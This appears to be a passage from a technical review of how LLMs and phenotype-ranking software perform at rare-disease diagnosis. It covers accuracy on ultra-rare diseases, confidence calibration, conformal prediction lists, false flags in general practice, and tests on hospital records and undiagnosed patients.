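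The scoring method could also understate LLMs' accuracy on the rarest diseases, because the names of those diseases are harder to match to a code. When Jiang and colleagues tested their matching program on synonyms from Orphanet, it found the right OMIM number for 39.6% of ultra-rare disease synonyms and 49.9% of less-rare ones. They then corrected Llama's ultra-rare score on the deliberately generous assumption that the program had missed right answers at the same rate as it missed synonyms, which raised the score from 4.6% to 11.6%. Matching errors could therefore explain some of the fall from 39.2%, but not most of it.

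### Profiles and recorded findings

A phenotype ranker relies on curated profiles, so it should do worse on diseases that curators have recorded little about. The results on Phenopacket Store may understate this problem because the test patients had unusually well-described diseases. In their study of combined lists, Jiang and colleagues found that these diseases had a median of 34 profile entries, even after the correction for overlapping publications, compared with 12 across all 8,553 candidate diseases. The ranker's nearly level accuracy may therefore not extend to the thousands of diseases with shorter profiles. An LLM's list can add most when a profile is short, because the ranker has little evidence to use.

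Jiang and colleagues' ranker could often identify an ultra-rare disease from a combination of ordinary findings, so unmistakable signs don't seem to explain its success on these diseases. About 25% of the rarest diseases have a finding that appears in no other disease's profile, compared with 18% of the more common ones. But when the researchers deleted all such findings from the profiles and the patients' records, the ranker's score on ultra-rare diseases didn't change. When they kept only findings shared by more than 100 diseases, it still ranked the right disease first for 16.8% of patients with ultra-rare diseases.

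A lack of recorded findings can't easily explain why the LLMs did so much worse on ultra-rare diseases, since a ranker given the same records showed no clear decline. In the test by Reese and colleagues, Exomiser led the LLMs even among the 1,805 patients with fewer than five findings, the sparsest group. The ranker from Jiang and colleagues scored only modestly lower on patients with one or two findings (19.4%) than on those with eight to eleven (24.0%).

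Which findings are missing matters more. Jiang and colleagues removed the most informative findings from each record and reran the tools on patients with ultra-rare diseases. For the boy with developmental delay, rod-cone dystrophy and polar cataract, this would mean removing the cataract first. The table shows Recall@1.

| Findings removed | The researchers' ranker | DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning |
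|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 18.6% |
| The most informative 30% | 16.6% | 5.6% |
| The most informative 50% | 13.9% | 4.5% |

The LLM's correct answers fell by more than two-thirds at the first step. The test is severe because real records don't always lack their most useful findings. But doctors often miss distinctive signs before they suspect a disease, and may look for them only afterwards.

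### Diseases that never reach the candidate list

Many diagnostic systems retrieve a limited set of candidate diseases from a database, then use an LLM to rank them. If the right disease isn't in the set, the LLM can't rank it. *When does retrieval beat direct LLM diagnosis in rare disease?* (Elmofty and Leser, 2026), cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that retrieval's advantage over direct LLM diagnosis depends on whether the right disease is in the set.

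A simple calculation shows why. Let r be the share of patients whose disease is among the retrieved candidates, and a the share of those patients for whom the system ranks it first. Then

Recall@1 = r × a

Suppose a two-step system retrieves a set of candidate diseases and then ranks the right disease first for 60% of the patients whose set includes it. Suppose also that an LLM answering directly, without a candidate set, ranks the right disease first for 30% of all patients. The two approaches are equally accurate when retrieval finds the right disease for 50% of patients. If retrieval finds it for 70%, the two-step system ranks it first for 42% of patients and is more accurate than the LLM alone. If retrieval finds it for only 40%, that figure falls to 24%, and the LLM alone is more accurate.

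*CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system in which several LLM agents reorder the first 30 candidates from a gene-based search. On RareBench, the right disease was missing from those 30 for 340 patients, or 30% of the total. Reordering raised Recall@1 by about 12.6 points overall. Since it could help only the other 70% of patients, the gain among them was about 18 points. A better LLM could improve the order further but could not raise Recall@1 above 70%.

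Adding candidates from a different ranker, LIRICAL, could recover many of the missing diseases. LIRICAL listed the right disease in its top 30 for 183 of the 340 patients and ranked it first for 35. Including its candidates would raise the share of patients whose candidate set contains the right disease from 70% to about 86%. The agents would then have up to 60 diseases to compare, and some of the gain could be lost if they ranked the longer list less accurately.

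A disease can be missed for reasons other than rarity. The search used in *CausalOdyssey* didn't retrieve the right disease for 51% of the 88 patients with autoimmune and rheumatic diseases in HMS, one of the RareBench sources. Such diseases usually lack the clear link between one gene and one disease that the search depends on. Jiang and colleagues tested their ranker on 27 HMS patients with ultra-rare diseases, and it got none right. Three had diseases with no findings in the database, but the ranker could have chosen the right disease for the other 24.

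An LLM's own list can supply some of the diseases that a ranker misses. For patients with ultra-rare diseases, Jiang and colleagues calculated that always choosing correctly between their ranker's first entry and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would give the right diagnosis for 39.2%, compared with 25.4% for the ranker alone. That potential gain is of little use to a doctor who can't tell which tool is right, and a classifier they trained to make the choice reached only 25.7%. The earlier experiment with Phenomizer, which merged whole lists, gained more, but it covered patients with diseases of every prevalence.

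### Patients with common conditions

Even the more common diseases in these tests are rare by ordinary standards. A general practitioner mostly sees patients with common illnesses, and a tool can wrongly suggest a rare disease for them. Recall on rare diseases doesn't measure this error. A program whose database covers mainly rare genetic diseases will make it for almost every patient with an ordinary migraine, because it has to rank a disease from that database first. A general LLM can name common conditions too, but a high score on Phenopacket Store isn't evidence that it does so when appropriate.

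Testing for both kinds of error requires a group that includes patients with common diseases and patients with rare ones. The dataset used for RareLens is one of the few large datasets of this kind. However, rare diseases are still far more common in it than in the general population, which makes the screening step look more reliable than it would be in practice.

Even specialists looking for rare diseases produce many suggestions per patient. *Cracking the code*, by Sendtner, Muecke and colleagues, compared the diagnostic program Isabel with interdisciplinary case conferences. For 100 patients with an average age of 44, the program and the conferences together made 727 suggestions. If each patient had one main diagnosis, most of these must have been wrong. That may be acceptable in a specialist conference, where experts can quickly dismiss a poor suggestion, but a general practitioner might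 have to refer the patient to check it.

The share of flagged patients who really have a rare disease depends heavily on where the tool is used. Suppose 1 in 500 patients at a general practice has a disease on a tool's list, and the tool flags 60% of those patients and 5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 patients, 200 have a listed disease, and the tool flags 120 of them. It also flags 4,990 of the 99,800 who don't. Only 120 of the 5,110 flagged patients, or about 2%, have a listed disease.

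The next table shows the same tool applied to 100,000 patients in three settings. The higher rates might apply to patients whom other doctors have already referred.

| Patients with a listed disease | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Share of flagged patients with a listed disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 120 | 4,990 | 80 | 2% |
| 1 in 20 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 2,000 | 39% |
| 1 in 4 | 15,000 | 3,750 | 10,000 | 80% |

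In general practice, reducing false flags would raise the share of flags that are correct more than finding more of the rare diseases would. A tool that caught all 200 patients would still wrongly flag 4,990 others, so the share would rise only from 2% to about 4%. Cutting the false flags from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 19%, even if the tool still missed 80 of the 200. To be right in half of its flags while still missing those 80, the tool could wrongly flag only about 1 in 830 patients without a listed disease.

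A flag raises a patient's chance of having a listed disease almost twelvefold, from 0.2% to a little over 2%. Even at that low chance, the flag can be useful if the next step is a few questions or a cheap blood test, but it would be a poor reason for an invasive biopsy. The absence of a flag is less informative, since it only lowers the chance from 0.2% to about 0.08%. A doctor who already had a good reason to suspect a rare disease should keep investigating even without a flag.

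The calculation assumes that the tool's error rates stay the same in every setting, which they may not. Specialist clinics often have many recorded findings for each patient, while a general practitioner may have two symptoms and a short note. Common illnesses can also cause the same symptoms as rare diseases. A false-flag rate measured at a specialist clinic could therefore be too low or too high for general practice, so the tool would need testing on general-practice patients.

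## Confidence scores: telling when the first entry is right

A tool that seldom ranks the right disease first could still be useful if doctors knew which of its first entries to trust. They can't judge this from the order of the list, because the first entry is only the disease ranked above the others. It might have a 90% chance of being right for one patient and a 5% chance for the next. Researchers therefore look for a confidence score that is higher when the first entry is more likely to be right. A tool with such a score can mark its first entry as likely to be right for some patients and give the rest an unmarked list. Coverage is the share of patients whose first entry is marked, and selective accuracy is the share of marked entries that are right.

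### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Of 100 first entries with a confidence of 80%, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers by their confidence and averages the mismatch between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Suppose a tool reports 90% confidence for 60 patients and is right for 30 of them, and reports 40% confidence for another 40 patients and is right for 16. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 40 points in the first group and equals it in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.24.

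A badly calibrated score can still separate right answers from wrong ones. If a tool gave 95% to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one, it would be far too confident in the wrong ones, but a cut-off at 93% would separate the two. A tool that was right for 20% of patients and gave every patient a confidence of 20% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to endorse. Researchers measure how well a score separates the two with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 being no better than guessing.

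### The confidence that LLMs state

The simplest way to get a confidence score from an LLM is to ask for one. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 multiple-choice questions from each of 20 medical specialties and asked each model to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 91.1%, with an ECE of 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate, at 90.4%, but more overconfident, with an ECE of 0.094. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less accurate than either but had the lowest ECE, 0.060. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 leading models on general questions, the most accurate model was also not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better.

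A low expected calibration error (ECE) on exam questions is weak evidence that a model is well calibrated on rare diseases. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.05. If it still stated 95% on diseases it got right 5% of the time, its ECE on those diseases would be 0.90. Calibration also varied by subject in the study by Boie and colleagues, from an average ECE of 0.041 for skin questions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

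A model's confidence can be especially misleading in ambiguous cases. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), one model was right every time under most test conditions, with an average confidence of 75% to 85%, so overall it was, if anything, too cautious. But when signs of moderate Alzheimer-type disease competed with signs of depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, and its average confidence was still 73%. Nine trials are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show how good overall results can hide overconfidence in one type of case.

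The same confidence percentage may also mean different things when it comes from different models. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* compares Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on oral autoimmune blistering diseases. Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.25 and Gemini's was 0.08, although the average squared difference between confidence and outcome was nearly the same for both.

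For open-ended lists of rare diseases, the best evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who asked LLMs to list five diseases with a confidence score for each. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42 on less-rare diseases and 0.73 on ultra-rare ones (below 10 per million). Its scores still separated right from wrong answers well on ultra-rare diseases, with an AUROC of about 0.90, while Llama-3.1-8B's did no better than chance. The small models also used only 5 to 14 distinct confidence values, so the researchers often couldn't isolate the most confident tenth of patients. The cut-off they could set for Llama included 92% of patients with ultra-rare diseases, and the model was right for about 5% of those included.

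Larger models did much better. In the tenth of ultra-rare cases where DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning gave its highest confidence scores, its first entry was right about 79% of the time, if ties are broken in its favour. But this accuracy may depend on complete records. Without reasoning, the same model was right about 76% of the time, but only 22% after the researchers removed the most informative 30% of each patient's findings.

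Researchers can measure an LLM's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, instead of asking it to state a figure. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that these probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence on American medical exam questions. On ultra-rare diseases, however, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.36, so they tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* tests a related signal, how improbable the name of a diagnosis is according to a model given the case. This signal had an AUROC of 0.67, which is better than guessing but too low for a dependable cut-off.

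### The ceiling on selective accuracy

A confidence score can pick out a tool's right answers but can't create more of them. Suppose the tool's first entry is right for a share p of N patients, and the system endorses a share c. It has pN right answers in total, so at most pN of its cN endorsements can be right. Therefore

selective accuracy ≤ p / c

and it also can't exceed 100%. Llama ranked the right disease first for 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases. Among 1,000 such patients, it has 46 right answers. If the system endorses 100 patients, even a perfect confidence score could find only those 46, and the other 54 endorsements would be wrong. The ceiling is 46%.

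A hospital can rearrange the formula to find the minimum accuracy it needs from a tool. If a system endorses the first entry for a tenth of patients, it can be right in at least half of those cases only if the tool's first entry is right for at least 5% of all patients. On ultra-rare diseases, all eight small LLMs in the test by Jiang and colleagues missed this threshold, while two of five medical models and all three versions of DeepSeek met it. If the hospital accepted lower coverage, a system using Llama with a perfect confidence score could endorse the first entry for up to 9.2% of patients and still be right half the time.

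The ceiling is higher if success means the right disease is anywhere in the top five, because p is then Recall@5. The table shows the ceilings for ultra-rare diseases when a system endorses a tenth of patients.

| Model | Recall@1 | Ceiling for the first entry | Recall@5 | Ceiling for the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-7B | 1.4% | 14% | 2.2% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.6% | 16% | 6.7% | 67% |
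| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.2% | 42% | 8.1% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 46% | 8.4% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.8% | 100% | 20.6% | 100% |

When endorsing the top five, four of the eight small models could in principle be right half the time. Such an endorsement would be less useful, since the doctor would still have to find the right disease among the five.

A real confidence score can fall far short of a high ceiling. Llama's ceiling is 100% when it endorses only 2% to 3% of patients, but it was right for only about 11% of the ultra-rare patients for whom its confidence was highest. The check can rule a tool out, but only a test on patients with known diagnoses can show that the endorsements are reliable.

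### The top score and the gap

Phenotype rankers score every candidate disease on one scale. This provides two simple confidence signals, the first entry's score and the gap between the first and second scores. The table shows three invented patients.

| Patient | First score | Second score | Third score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 29 | 27 | 1 |
| B | 18 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

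Patient A has many specific findings that several diseases share, so the leading candidates all score high and any of them could be right. One disease fits patient B far better than the rest. Patient C's disease is missing from the database, and a single partial match puts a wrong disease ahead.

A system that endorsed the highest top score would choose patient A, whose first entry is barely ahead of the second. The gap avoids this mistake by removing whatever raises all of a patient's scores together. If each score is a level b shared by all the patient's candidates plus a part r specific to the disease, then

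gap = (b + r₁) − (b + r₂) = r₁ − r₂

The shared level can reflect just how many findings a doctor recorded, and removing that effect helps. But the shared level can also show whether anything in the database fits the patient. Patient C's top score of 9 suggests that nothing does, but the gap doesn't show this because it is the same as patient B's. Comparing the first score with the average of all the others wouldn't show it either, because that also cancels the shared level.

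### Exomiser and the researchers' ranker

Jiang and colleagues tested both signals on Exomiser, run without genetic data, for 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases. Exomiser ranked the right gene first for 13.3% of them. Among the tenth of patients with the largest gaps, it was right for 29.0% (95% confidence interval 17.7% to 42.7%). The researchers couldn't pick out a top tenth by top score alone, because the 228 highest-scoring patients were tied. Depending on how they broke the tie, Exomiser was right for between 0% and 4.3% of the chosen patients, which is worse than choosing at random. When they chose patients by the p-value Exomiser gives each entry, it was right for 7.5%.

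The tie doesn't fully explain the gap's advantage. Among the other 711 patients, accuracy was still 28.5 points higher in the 10% with the largest gaps than in the 10% with the highest scores. But genetic data would break many of the ties, so the result may not hold for Exomiser as hospitals normally use it.

The difference was also large for the researchers' own ranker, whose first entry was right for about 25% of patients with ultra-rare diseases. Selective accuracy was 45.8% when they endorsed the 10% of first entries with the highest scores, and 81.0% when they endorsed the 10% with the largest gaps. The researchers then combined the ranker with each of four small LLMs. They kept the LLM's first entry if it was in the ranker's top five and otherwise used the ranker's first entry. Selective accuracy for these combinations was between 74% and 81%. It was between 2% and 18% when the same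 LLMs were used alone and entries were endorsed based on the LLMs' stated confidence.

A further experiment supports the idea that the top score was less reliable as a confidence measure because it included a level shared with other diseases' scores. Subtracting the tenth-highest score from the first raised selective accuracy from 45.8% to 74.1%, while subtracting the median score of all 8,553 diseases raised it only to 47.1%. The level that matters is therefore the one shared by the few highest-scoring diseases, and the second-highest score estimates it well.

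The ranker was right for more than 80% of the endorsed patients, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning was right for only 44%. DeepSeek did better on them than on ultra-rare cases generally, but its low accuracy shows that they weren't simply easy to diagnose. Endorsed patients had more recorded findings than the others, and more of those findings pointed to the same disease, so the ranker didn't depend on one unmistakable sign.

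The 81% is much less certain than the advantage of the gap. Weighting each disease equally lowers it to 64.6%. In a sample of the patients, removing the most informative 30% of findings lowered the ranker's selective accuracy from 83% to 62%, and removing half lowered it to 40%. The largest drop came under the stricter correction for leakage, which probably removes too much. The ranker was then right for only 12.3% of endorsed patients. The possible accuracy for new patients therefore varies very widely, but across that range endorsed entries were 2.4 to 3.3 times as likely to be right as the ranker's average first entry.

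### Why the scores can't show which signal to use

The choice of score can change which signal works better, the top score or the gap between the first two scores, even when the ranking stays the same. LIRICAL reports both a combined likelihood ratio and a probability for each disease, and both put the diseases in the same order. When Jiang and colleagues used likelihood ratios, the gap had an AUROC 0.056 higher than the top score's, but when they used probabilities, it was 0.281 lower. LIRICAL's probability for the first entry was close to 100% in about 80% of cases. In 28% of cases, the second entry's probability was so close to the first's that the calculated gap was zero, even if their likelihood ratios were far apart.

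Jiang and colleagues proved that a hospital can't, in general, choose between the signals by studying the scores of its undiagnosed patients alone. For example, two hospitals could have patients with exactly the same scores, with top scores and gaps that vary independently. At one hospital, the first entry is right whenever the gap is above its median, while at the other it is right whenever the top score is above its median. The tool is right for half the patients at both.

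If each hospital endorses the first entry for the half of its patients with the largest gaps, all the endorsements are right at the first hospital but only half are right at the second. Endorsing by the top score instead reverses these results. Because the two hospitals have identical scores, no calculation that uses only the scores can show which measure works better at which hospital. To choose between the measures, a hospital needs patients with confirmed diagnoses or information beyond the scores.

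The researchers couldn't test patient C's problem on rare diseases, because every disease they tried to diagnose was in the database. They used searches for scientific papers instead. A program ranked 5,183 abstracts by relevance to each of 300 scientific claims, and the researchers hid a random quarter of the abstracts, which left 24% of the claims with no relevant abstract to find. When a relevant abstract remained, the gap was better than the top score for judging whether the first result was right (AUROC 0.83 against 0.75). The gap was worse for judging whether any relevant abstract remained (0.68 against 0.72). This suggests that a large gap would be a poor reason to assume that an undiagnosed patient's disease is on the list, though nobody has measured how often that assumption would fail.

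### Wrong endorsements and patients without one

The researchers marked the first entry as reliable for a tenth of 2,000 patients with diseases of every prevalence. That entry was right for 71.0% of those marked, so about three in ten had a wrong disease marked as reliable. Such an error can lead to unnecessary tests for the patient and relatives, and to misleading advice about having children.

Of the 58 wrong first entries, 15 were related closely enough to the right disease that the same genetic test or panel could have found it, and 41 had no relation that the researchers could detect. Jiang and colleagues wrote that most of the errors would still have led to the right test, with 73% pointing to the gene responsible, but their own grading doesn't support this. The 73% appears to be a share of all 200 endorsed patients, including those whose first entry was right. Even a closely related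 wrong entry can do harm. In 7 of the 15, one disease was dominant and the other recessive, so the family could have been given the wrong risk for future children.

Endorsements also depended on the number of recorded findings. None of the 217 patients with one or two findings received an endorsement, compared with 24.6% of those with more than 15. The ranker was only slightly less accurate for the patients with few findings than for those with eight to eleven. They went without endorsements mainly because gaps tend to grow as doctors record more findings. This would disadvantage people at their first appointment and patients of clinics that don't code findings in detail. Correcting for the number and type of findings reduced the dependence, but it also lowered selective accuracy on ultra-rare diseases from 81.0% to at most 70.7%.

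The cut-offs are estimated from past cases, so they don't guarantee accuracy. Jiang and colleagues calculated that certifying 80% accuracy while endorsing a tenth of patients would take about 2,660 endorsed cases, or about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases. Phenopacket Store has 4,780. So many are needed because the measured accuracy was about 81%, and it takes thousands of cases to tell that from slightly less than 80%. Certifying 70% would take only about 50 endorsed cases, or 500 patients. Both calculations treat patients as independent, but results for patients with the same disease tend to agree, so the 939 ultra-rare cases in the sample carried only about as much information as 270 to 320 independent ones.

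### Lists whose length varies

A tool can list more diseases when its prediction is less certain, rather than naming only one. Conformal prediction sets the length of the list so that it contains the right disease for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. The method can work with any tool that scores the candidates.

The method starts with a calibration set of patients whose diagnoses are known. Suppose there are 99 of them. A tool gives every candidate disease a probability, and the researchers sort the probabilities it gave to the patients' true diseases from highest to lowest. If the lists should include the true disease for 90% of patients, they take the value in position 0.9 × (99 + 1), which is the 90th. If that value is 0.08, every later patient's list contains all the diseases with a probability of at least 0.08. A patient with probabilities of 0.85, 0.07 and 0.03 gets a list of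 one disease, while a patient with 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 gets a list of four.

The probabilities don't have to be calibrated for this to work, but new patients do have to come from the same population as the calibration patients. At the 95% level, the method guarantees that 95% of lists will include the right disease, but an individual patient's list may be much less reliable. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) therefore overstates the guarantee when it describes a 95% list containing diseases B and D as a 95% probability that the patient has one of the two.

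Eye2Gene is one of the few applications to rare diseases. Pontikos, Woof and colleagues (2025), in *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene*, trained it to rank 63 genes from scans of a patient's retina. Its top five genes included the right one for 83.9% of patients. The researchers then used 677 other patients to calibrate lists of varying length, aiming to include the right gene 90% of the time. These lists averaged 8.1 genes and included the right one 90.5% of the time.

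Every patient in that test had a fault in one of the 63 genes, but researchers have linked at least 281 genes to inherited retinal disease. If the boy with rod-cone dystrophy had a fault in one of the other genes, Eye2Gene could not list the right gene. Pontikos and colleagues estimate that the 63 genes cover more than 90% of European patients with a genetic diagnosis. If the genes covered exactly 90%, the lists would include the right gene for about 81% of these patients, instead of the 90.5% in the test.

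### When the promised error rate fails

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, worked out how far a tool can fall short of its target when it lists only diseases already in its data. If the target is 90% and 15% of new patients have a disease absent from those data, the lists can include the right disease for at most 85% of patients. The figure could possibly be as low as 75%, because the lists may also miss the right disease for a further 10% of all patients.

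They add an entry that stands for "a disease not seen before". To judge when a list needs it, they build on an old method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new species. The chance that the next patient has an unseen disease is roughly the number of diseases seen exactly once, divided by the number of patients. If 60 of 500 calibration patients have a disease that nobody else in the group has, the estimate is 12%. The guarantee still holds with the extra entry, but the entry doesn't give the doctor a disease to test for.

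A phenotype ranker can name a disease it has a profile for even if the calibration data doesn't include that disease, but the cut-off may then be wrong. Jiang and colleagues used a related conformal method to decide when to endorse the ranker's first entry, then tested it on diseases they had kept out of the calibration data. The method exceeded its promised error rate in 11% to 44% of their trials. A hospital would regularly face the same problem, since no calibration set could include every rare disease its patients might have.

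Even when the calibration data include every disease, a method can do well on average and still fail on the rarest. In an image-recognition example from *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023), standard conformal lists included "water jug" for only 50.8% of the pictures that showed one. A diagnostic method could similarly include the right disease for 90% of patients overall by doing well on neurofibromatosis, while leaving out diseases with one or two patients. Setting a separate cut-off for each disease would prevent this, but most rare diseases have too few patients. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, found that existing methods produced either short lists that often missed rare classes or extremely long ones. They developed methods that allow a compromise, but tested them on pictures of plants and animals,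 not on patients.

The guarantee also averages over all the lists, including the long ones. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) shows that the error rate can be much higher than guaranteed among selected lists, such as when a doctor might act only on those with one or two diseases. Suppose 100 patients get lists that are guaranteed to include the right disease 90% of the time, and 20 of those lists name a single disease. All ten permitted errors could be among those 20, so half of the lists that looked most certain would be wrong.

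## Results on hospital records and undiagnosed patients

Published cases come with a tidy list of findings and a known diagnosis, but hospital doctors may write notes for years without knowing which findings matter, and the patient's disease may not be in any catalogue. Researchers who used diagnostic software on patients whom specialists had failed to diagnose found a diagnosis for roughly 5% to 10%.

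### How hospital records differ from published cases

Hospital records are long and scattered. For *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes*, Shyr, Hu and colleagues (2026) gathered 16,357 notes on 143 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, all written before the Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN) began to evaluate the patients. The median patient had 18 notes, but a quarter had more than 113. About two-thirds of the notes were progress notes, which are routine updates written during care. For the boy with developmental delay, rod-cone dystrophy and polar cataract, the retinal disease might be in a letter from an eye clinic and the delay in a therapist's report, and his lens might not have been examined yet.

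Many patients never get a diagnosis. According to *Short-read genome sequencing at population scale*, the rare-disease pilot of Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project diagnosed 25% of 2,183 patients, and France's national programme diagnosed 30.6% of 12,737. *One-Sided Matching Portal (OSMP)* gives three broad reasons why sequencing fails. The condition may not come from a single gene, or the test may be unable to detect the variant. The third is that nobody may have linked the gene or variant to a disease yet, in which case a list of known diseases can't contain the right answer.

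A high score in a study of hospital records may apply only to patients whom doctors eventually diagnosed, and it may depend on information that doctors recorded late in the diagnostic process.

### Extracting findings from notes

Phenotype rankers need HPO terms, and picking them out of hundreds of notes by hand takes a long time. RARE-PHENIX, a program by Shyr, Hu and colleagues, automates this in three steps. First, an LLM marks the phrases that describe abnormalities. The program then retrieves the ten HPO terms closest in meaning to each phrase, and an LLM chooses one of them or none. Finally, a model trained on 2,671 UDN patients from 11 other sites ranks the terms, placing the most informative first and vague ones, such as fatigue, later.

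The researchers compared the results for the 143 Vanderbilt patients with the terms that UDN clinicians had chosen, a median of 17 per patient. With the best LLM, the first two steps recovered 71% of the clinicians' terms, and 43% of the terms produced were on the clinicians' lists. The extra terms weren't necessarily mistakes, since a clinician may leave out a real finding that seems unhelpful. The sorting step raised the share of matching terms in the first ten by 11 to 14 percentage points compared with a random order.

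Clinicians reviewed 271 of the missed terms and attributed only 3% to failures to extract a clearly documented finding. The notes described most of the other findings indirectly. For example, one note read "both feet appear to be small" where the clinicians had chosen the HPO term "short foot". A few findings from physical examinations weren't in the notes. The 3% figure understates the program's failures, because the program is also meant to recognise indirect descriptions. A ranker can't use a term it never receives, although the program sometimes supplied a related or broader term instead.

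The experiment stopped before diagnosis, so it doesn't show how much the missing 29% of terms would affect the diagnosis. The effect probably depends on which terms are missing, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro did far worse when Jiang and colleagues removed the most informative findings.

### A benchmark of discharge summaries

In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on findings extracted automatically from hospital notes. They sampled 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Software found mentions of rare diseases in the notes of 223 patients. Four medical students then checked whether each mention was a genuine rare disease in that patient, and at least three of them agreed for 145 patients.

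These patients had 120 different rare diseases and an average of 128 extracted findings each, far more than in the usual benchmarks. Five open LLMs each listed ten possible diseases per patient based on these findings. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked a correct disease first for 19.3% of patients and included one in its first ten for 35.2%. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical version of an earlier Llama model, scored 11.0% and 25.5%. The test included none of the strongest commercial models, so the results are weak evidence of how well current systems would do.

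The findings and the diagnosis came from the same discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. By then, the doctors may have known about the rare disease for years, and the findings could include tests they ordered because of it. That would make the task easier than a real first diagnosis. The task was harder in other ways, because a patient with a rare disease may be in hospital for pneumonia or a broken hip, and many of the 128 findings would then be unrelated to the disease the LLM had to name.

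Eiz AlDin and colleagues argue that most failures came from poor ranking, not missing information, because patients typically had at least one finding from the right disease's profile. One shared finding is weak evidence for this, since by their count a single finding can be linked to as many as 1,026 rare diseases. They also found that the patients whom LLMs diagnosed correctly shared many more findings with the disease's profile, which suggests that missing or atypical findings explain some of the failures.

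### Patients referred to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network

A fairer test uses only what doctors knew before they found the answer. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on 90 Vanderbilt patients whom the network diagnosed between November 2016 and April 2024. The median age at first symptoms was 7.6 months, and the median time from first symptoms to the end of the evaluation was 7.6 years. The LLMs received the summary that the network prepares when it takes on a patient, which includes the results of any earlier genetic tests.

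Each LLM wrote one list of genetic diseases and another of non-genetic ones, with reasons and suggested tests for each entry. Two doctors graded the lists without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4o's lists included the exact disease for 13.3% of patients (95% confidence interval 7.8% to 21.9%), and Llama-3.1-8B's did for 10.0% (5.4% to 17.9%). Also counting answers with the right condition but the wrong genetic subtype raised the figures to 23.3% and 16.7%.

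The network's doctors had diagnosed 5 of the 90 patients (5.6%) by clinical review, and the researchers found GPT-4o's rate, 12 of 90, significantly higher. Their statistical test treated the 5.6% as exact, although it came from only five patients. An ordinary comparison of two groups with these counts gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

The two rates also measure different things. GPT-4o's rate counted every patient whose disease appeared anywhere in its two lists, while the doctors' rate counted only diagnoses they had made. It might have left out cases where a doctor suspected the right disease but needed sequencing to confirm it. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so it could draw on research published after the doctors had reviewed some of these patients. The result is still useful, because a list costs around three cents, takes five seconds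 to produce, and names the right disease for about one in eight such patients. But for the other seven, a doctor would have to check entries that are all wrong.

### DeepRare at two Chinese hospitals

Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare, their agent system, on records from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai and a children's hospital in Hunan. To protect patients' privacy, they used only models they could run locally. Some patients had exome data and diagnoses confirmed by genetic testing. The table shows how often DeepRare ranked the right disease first.

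| Patients | Information | DeepRare, Recall@1 | Comparison, Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 975 at Xinhua | Findings | 58% | – |
| 163 of these | Findings | 64.4% | 54.6% (five physicians) |
| 168 at Xinhua with exome data | Findings | 39.9% | – |
| The same 168 | Findings and exome | 69.1% | 55.9% (Exomiser) |
| 162 in Hunan with exome data | Findings | 33.3% | – |
| The same 162 | Findings and exome | 63.6% | 58.0% (Exomiser) |

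DeepRare's score at Xinhua using findings alone ranged from 39.9% to 64.4%, depending on which patients the researchers chose. Patients with exome data may have been harder to diagnose, since doctors often order sequencing when the findings aren't enough for a diagnosis. A hospital that expected 58% could therefore see a lower score if it used DeepRare only for its most difficult patients.

With exome data, DeepRare beat Exomiser by about 22 patients out of 168 in Shanghai and 9 out of 162 in Hunan. The Hunan lead could be due to chance. DeepRare uses Exomiser as one of its tools, so the comparison mainly shows what the LLM and its searches added to Exomiser's ranking. Zhao and colleagues ran both systems, and Exomiser's results can depend heavily on its settings.

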